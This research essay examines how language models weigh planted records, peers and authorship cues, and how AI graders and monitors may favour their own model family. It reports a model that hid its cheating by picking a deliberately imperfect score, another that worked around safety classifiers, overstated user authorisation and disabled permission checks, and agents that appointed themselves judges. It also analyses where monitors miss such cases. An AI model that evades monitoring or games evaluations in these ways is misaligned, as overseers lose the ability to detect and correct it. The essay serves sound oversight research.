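*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) gives an example of a guess turning into a record. An agent concludes, without checking, that a customer is on the enterprise plan, and saves this as a note. Days later, a new session searches the saved notes and gets this one back as a tool result. Because the note now has an identifier and a timestamp, the guess looks like a finding, even though nobody has learned anything new about the customer.

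Bronder asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code of an invented item and allowed it to abstain. The only information about the item was a planted code, which was usually wrong. When the code appeared in an earlier assistant message, the model gave it in none of 22 scorable trials. When it appeared in a tool result, the model gave the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials. A repetition four days later produced the same pattern, with 0 of 24 for the assistant message and 7 of 24 for the tool result.

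A third test suggests that the tool channel was not the main cause. The user announced two records in advance, one in a tool result and one in plain text, and asked the model to inspect both. The model gave the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool result contained it, and in all 60 when the plain text did. In the earlier tests, the user had asked the model to retrieve a record, and only the tool result met that request. The model may therefore have been influenced mainly by whether the user had presented the text as something to rely on. It had no evidence that the code was wrong, so giving it was not an obvious mistake.

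Marking the record as unchecked didn't help. With extra fields that included this warning, the model still gave the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials, and it gave a correct code in only 3 of 12, down from 11 of 12. The samples are small and the fields changed several things at once, but the results suggest that a warning can make a model less likely to use good information without protecting it from bad information. A reliable checking tool worked far better. In a separate run, Claude used one in all 144 conversations and was right every time.

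### What anonymity hides

Anonymity removes useful evidence when some agents are more reliable than others, but not when they are equally reliable, as copies of one model are. Suppose two agents answer questions with two options, one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 42% of questions, and the better agent will be right in 86% of those cases. A model that can identify the better agent can always follow it and be right 90% of the time. Without that information, and with no way to judge the arguments, it has to guess whenever the agents disagree and will be right only 75% of the time.

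Choi and colleagues acknowledge that identity can be useful, and they tested whether anonymity stops agents from learning from an expert. Removing the labels reduced conformity by a third, whether the peer had a doctor persona or a general assistant persona. But the two personas were about equally accurate on the medical questions, so the doctor persona had no real extra expertise to learn from. The published debate prompt also labels a peer's answer only "Agent Opinion 1", so the model reading it isn't told that the peer is playing a doctor. The sample may also have been tiny, because the reported rates for the doctor, 52.17% and 34.78%, are exactly what 12 and 8 switches out of 23 would give.

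Models can use information about a peer's reliability. Batra and colleagues described a peer as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, and gave it a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The table shows how much each change multiplied the odds that the agent would choose the peer's answer over its own previous one.

| Change in the peer's description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
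|---|---|---|---|
| From a poor record to a strong one | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| From ordinary person to professor | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |

All three models trusted a professor with a poor record less than a peer with no description. Putting the record ahead of the title is roughly right, since a record on similar questions is more direct evidence, but the experiment doesn't show whether the models gave the record the right amount of weight.

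Models can also infer which peers are reliable from a history of earlier exchanges. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models identified the most reliable of four peers more than 90% of the time on one set of exam questions. On harder questions, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash did so more than 85% of the time, while two small Qwen models did so 40% to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

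Hiding names doesn't remove a stronger model's influence. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) reports that a Qwen2.5-7B agent lost more accuracy when its misleading peers were copies of Qwen2.5-14B than when they were copies of Qwen2.5-7B. The paper attributes this to the peers' perceived expertise, but better-written arguments could have the same effect without any label.

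A compromise would be to give each agent a fixed pseudonym. The others could then learn from its record without knowing which model it is or which answers are their own. The software would have to keep the pseudonyms and records itself so that agents couldn't forge them.

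## Developers' tests of models that grade and monitor other models

AI developers rely on language models to check other models, often from the same family. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls the company's automated behavioural audit "the most comprehensive alignment test we run". The audit tests a new model in simulated situations for behaviour such as deceiving users or acting without approval. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes about 4,100 investigations per model, most of them containing many conversations. People couldn't read that much, so Claude models assess the transcripts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers automated monitoring of the company's internal use of its models.

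Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, describes a check for whether the model had deliberately underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities. The check depended heavily on one grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 1,000 transcripts from 0 to 10 for signs of underperformance and, separately, for anything concerning. A researcher then read the twenty transcripts or parts of transcripts that scored above 1 for underperformance or above 3 for concern, and found a real problem in one. Mythos Preview had found the answers to a task and used them to train unfairly accurate models, then chose a worse-scoring but still unfair solution because a perfect score would look suspicious.

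Reviewers who read only the flagged transcripts can catch false alarms, but they will miss any bad transcript that the grader scored too leniently to flag. With a cut-off of 1, a single point of leniency could mean that no person ever sees the transcript.

### Anthropic's self-preference test

Anthropic's concern is that a Claude grader might go easy on another Claude model, intentionally or by accident. To test for this, the company had a weaker model generate transcripts of an agent at work. In some, the agent did something unacceptable, such as giving itself more permissions or misleading the user. The grader scored how safe the behaviour was, after a prompt told it that either Claude or another frontier model had produced the transcript. The difference between the two scores for the same transcript is the measure of self-preference. These are the results from the Mythos Preview and Mythos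 5.1 cards:

| Grader | Leniency towards transcripts credited to Claude, on a ten-point scale |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Measurable, especially when the system message said the grader was Claude |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in three of four versions of the test, but weaker than in Haiku 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Less than 0.2 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview (an earlier version) | Less than 0.1 points, not statistically significant |
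| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.1 points |

Haiku 4.5's reaction to the system message fits the finding by Lehr and colleagues that models favour whichever company's name the system message gives them.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 also favoured transcripts credited to Claude, and that Mythos 5.1 is the first model since Opus 4.7 to do so clearly. Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 came out in between, so by this account none of them showed a clear bias. The bias has therefore not declined steadily from one model to the next.

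The results for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1 may differ more in precision than in size. Whether an average of 0.1 points counts as significant depends on how many transcripts the test includes. If the gap between a transcript's two scores has a standard deviation of one point, the number needed is about

$$\left(\frac{1.96\times 1}{0.1}\right)^2\approx 384$$

With 100 transcripts, the same bias would usually look like noise.

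An average change of 0.1 points could come from many one-point changes, which would matter only near a cut-off. It could also come from a label that changed one score in a hundred from 0 to 10, which would let a seriously harmful action pass. Khullar and colleagues saw reversals of about that size when Claude Opus 4 rated document leaks, though the cue was placement, not a label. Anthropic could distinguish the two cases by reporting how often the label moved a score across the threshold for human review.

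Including safe transcripts may also make the average effect look smaller. A transcript with nothing wrong in it might score close to 10 under either label, so leniency could barely raise its score. If half the transcripts were like this, an average effect of 0.1 points would mean 0.2 points on the unsafe ones. This applies to the test Anthropic described for Mythos Preview, where only some transcripts were unsafe. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic mentions only transcripts with unacceptable behaviour.

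Neither description includes a blind condition, so the gap could come entirely from harshness towards other developers' models, which GPT-5.5 showed in the experiment by Chae and colleagues. Such harshness in a monitor would make comparisons between companies unfair, but it wouldn't help a Claude model misbehave undetected.

### What the test leaves out

Anthropic calls the effect in Mythos 5.1 "self-recognition bias", but the grader doesn't have to recognise anything, because the prompt names the author. To avoid recognition, Anthropic took all the transcripts from a Haiku-class model that was not among the graders. This isolates the effect of the label, but the test doesn't cover the situation that prompted it, in which a grader recognises, without being told, that a transcript came from a model like itself.

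Anthropic's test also doesn't measure the effect of placement. The test is off-policy because the grader reads a finished transcript by another model, and that transcript doesn't appear in the grader's own turn. Khullar and colleagues found that placement affected monitors much more than naming the author did. A model could therefore score close to zero on this test and still show self-attribution bias when an application asks it to check its own last step.

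A grader can also be lenient because it reasons like the model it is grading, whoever it believes the author to be. Claude Opus 4.6 graded an evaluation of how well models follow Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Anthropic acknowledges that a model may score well just because it reasons like the grader. The company doesn't think this affected the results much, and cites an earlier self-preference test in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. But a test that changes only the label can't measure the effect of shared reasoning, because the reasoning in the transcript is the same under both labels. If Claude models share a mistaken view of when an agent may delete a file, a Claude grader will approve the deletion whoever it believes the agent to be.

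The grader might also behave better because it detects the test. A synthetic transcript that explicitly states which company's model wrote it could easily look like a test of fairness. Newer models seem to react to signs of testing quite often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher out of 10 on a measure of whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. These figures come from the behavioural audit, not from the self-preference test, so they show only that the problem is plausible.

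The audit separately measures self-serving bias, defined as unprompted differential treatment that favours the model or its developer. This covers grading as well as other behaviour, such as recommending the developer's products without good reason. The card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, has a section on this bias. Using Claude models to look for it is somewhat circular, since a judge with the same bias might fail to flag the behaviour.

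### Telling real users from imitations

Text still contains clues about who wrote it after its label is removed, and newer Claude models are getting better at using them. Anthropic tested whether models could tell messages written by people from a model's imitations, using internal transcripts from Claude Code, its programming agent. A generator model wrote the imitations by expanding a summary of each user message into a full message, given a description of the user and the assistant's preceding replies. A judge model then compared the real transcript with the imitation and gave the probability that each contained the human's messages.

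Anthropic ran this test with Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and each model judged its own imitations. More capable models were more accurate. Mythos Preview also wrote more convincing imitations, with long file paths, natural typing errors, unexplained commands and shorter messages. Haiku 4.5 often mistook these features for signs of AI writing.

Anthropic concludes that models are improving faster at detecting imitations than at producing them. Each model judged imitations it had written itself, so accuracy could rise only if detection improved faster than imitation. But a model may be unusually good at spotting its own imitations, for instance because it finds their wording predictable. Having every model judge every other model's imitations would separate general skill at detection from a model's familiarity with its own writing.

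The task was also easier than a working agent's. The judge saw both versions side by side and knew that one was real, while an agent sees a single conversation. And the generator worked from summaries, which may have left out details a real user would have mentioned.

The ability to detect that a model wrote a message matters for two common uses of such messages. Developers test agents with simulated users, and an agent that detects the simulation has a clue that it is being tested. In multi-agent systems, a managing model may write its instructions into the user's turn, where they carry the user's authority, but the assistant might be able to tell that no person wrote them. The experiment measured only detection, not whether a model trusts or obeys a message less once it detects that another model wrote it.

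### Fair grades, but a preferred judge

An independent test found little sign that coding agents favour their own maker when they grade code. *The Quiet Bundling* (2026) grew out of a university class in which Claude Code built a "council" of models from five companies and always made Claude the chairman. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent program, and repeated the tests with newer models.

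In the grading study, each agent scored 25 pieces of Python code that ranged across five levels of quality. The prompt randomly credited the code to Claude, Codex or a human programmer, or named no author. Claude graded code credited to Claude and to Codex about the same, and code credited to a human higher. Codex slightly preferred code credited to itself over code credited to Claude, but also rated code credited to a human a little higher. These results agree with the small preference for human names that Popov found in newer models. But the study used only 25 pieces of code, so it would probably have missed a bias as small as the one in Mythos 5.1.

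The agents did favour their makers when they had to choose a model for a job. In 25 programming tasks, they had to add a feature that called an AI model, and could use any company's software development kit (SDK), the ready-made code for such calls. Given a free choice, Claude used Anthropic's kit more than 80% of the time and Codex used OpenAI's essentially every time. The researchers then told each agent that the rival's kit was faster and better documented, and backed this with invented figures. Codex mostly switched, but Claude still chose Anthropic's kit 88% of the time.

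In another study, the agents designed evaluation systems for 30 high-stakes scenarios, including election certification, clinical trials and AI safety review. Half needed one model in a position of authority, and the other half needed an evaluator for each of four models' outputs. When the prompt listed no candidates, both agents nearly always appointed their own model. When it recommended a competitor, Codex usually followed the recommendation, but Claude still appointed itself 92% of the time.

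Claude's persistence seems to come mostly from Claude Code, the program around the model, which adds a system message and a list of "skills", one of which concerns Anthropic's API. In one reasoning trace, the model referred to this skill when explaining why it would use Claude despite the benchmark figures. When the researchers repeated the tests with Opus 4.6 through the API, without Claude Code, the model chose Anthropic's kit 22% of the time, and 16% when the prompt favoured OpenAI's. It appointed itself judge against a recommendation in 7% of cases, compared with 92% in Claude Code.

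This explanation is better supported for the choice of kit than for the choice of judge. The skill is not named in any of the judge study's reasoning traces, and the researchers suggest that Claude Code may instead give the model a general tendency to prefer Claude. Testing without Claude Code also removes the rest of its system message, along with the skill. Under either explanation, a test of the model alone would have poorly predicted how the product behaves.

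These choices can determine which model grades which. They are not judgments of identical text, since two companies' software kits differ. But a developer who asks Claude Code to build an evaluation without naming a judge will probably get Claude as the judge. If the evaluation covers Claude's output, a model from the same family will then grade it, even though nobody deliberately chose that arrangement.

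### Choosing a grader or a monitor

Hiding the source is the easiest precaution, and it removes the effect that Anthropic's test measures. Software can delete the names of models and companies from a transcript, including those in file names and system messages, and keep the true author in a separate record. The grader's instructions can also omit that the grader is Claude, which may help with models like Haiku 4.5. Redaction can't remove style, and it hides authorship even when that is useful evidence. A monitor might reasonably look harder at an agent known for cheating on tests. The software can provide that extra scrutiny without naming the agent, by sending more of that agent's transcripts to people.

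Grading in a fresh context, as Khullar and colleagues recommend, removes the authorship cue that comes from where the text appears in the conversation. The monitor also needs the user's original request, because an agent's summary may misstate it. While monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. A monitor that read only the agent's account could not detect the overstatement.

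A grader from a different family helps with style and shared reasoning, which the other two precautions leave in place. It is not a complete solution, because models from different companies share a taste for model-written text, and they may also share mistakes. Nor does a disagreement between two graders show which one is biased. The comparison that Gabriel Wu proposed for monitors can help. Suppose models A and B each grade the safety of both models' actions, with these average scores:

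| Grader | Actions by A | Actions by B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| B | 7.6 | 7.4 |

Grader A scores its own model's actions at 8.0 and those of B's model at 7.5. Grader B also scores the actions of A's model higher, at 7.6 compared with 7.4 for its own, so some of A's half-point gap probably reflects real differences in safety rather than self-preference. Across both graders, the average score is (8.0 + 7.4)/2 = 7.70 for a grader's own model and (7.5 + 7.6)/2 = 7.55 for the other model, a difference of 0.15 points. Even that difference could come from blind spots that a grader shares with its own model, so people still need to check some of the cases.

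The transcripts that researchers read should include some that the grader did not flag. In the check for underperformance, about 980 of the 1,000 transcripts fell below the threshold. If researchers read 100 of these at random and found no problem, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the 980, or about 29 transcripts, had one. Random reading is much less useful for very rare behaviour. The workarounds by Mythos 5.1, together with cases where it launched other agents with permission checks disabled, made up less than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored. Researchers would have to read about 30,000 outputs without finding such a case to rule out a rate above 0.01% with the same confidence.

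Developers could extend the self-preference test to cover the cues it now leaves out. They would collect harmful actions that a model had really taken, along with harmless ones for comparison, and have monitors rate each action in several formats:

| Comparison | What a difference would measure |
|---|---|
| The conversation in which the model acted, against a new one that names no author | Mainly the effect of placement |
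| A new conversation that names Claude as the author, against one that names nobody | The effect of the label |
| A Claude monitor against one from another family, both in new conversations that name nobody | Strictness, shared blind spots and reactions to style |

The most useful result for each format would be the share of harmful actions the monitor approves at the threshold the developer actually uses. Developers should also run the test inside the finished product, because the system message in Claude Code changed Opus 4.6's choice of judge far more than any recommendation in the prompt did.
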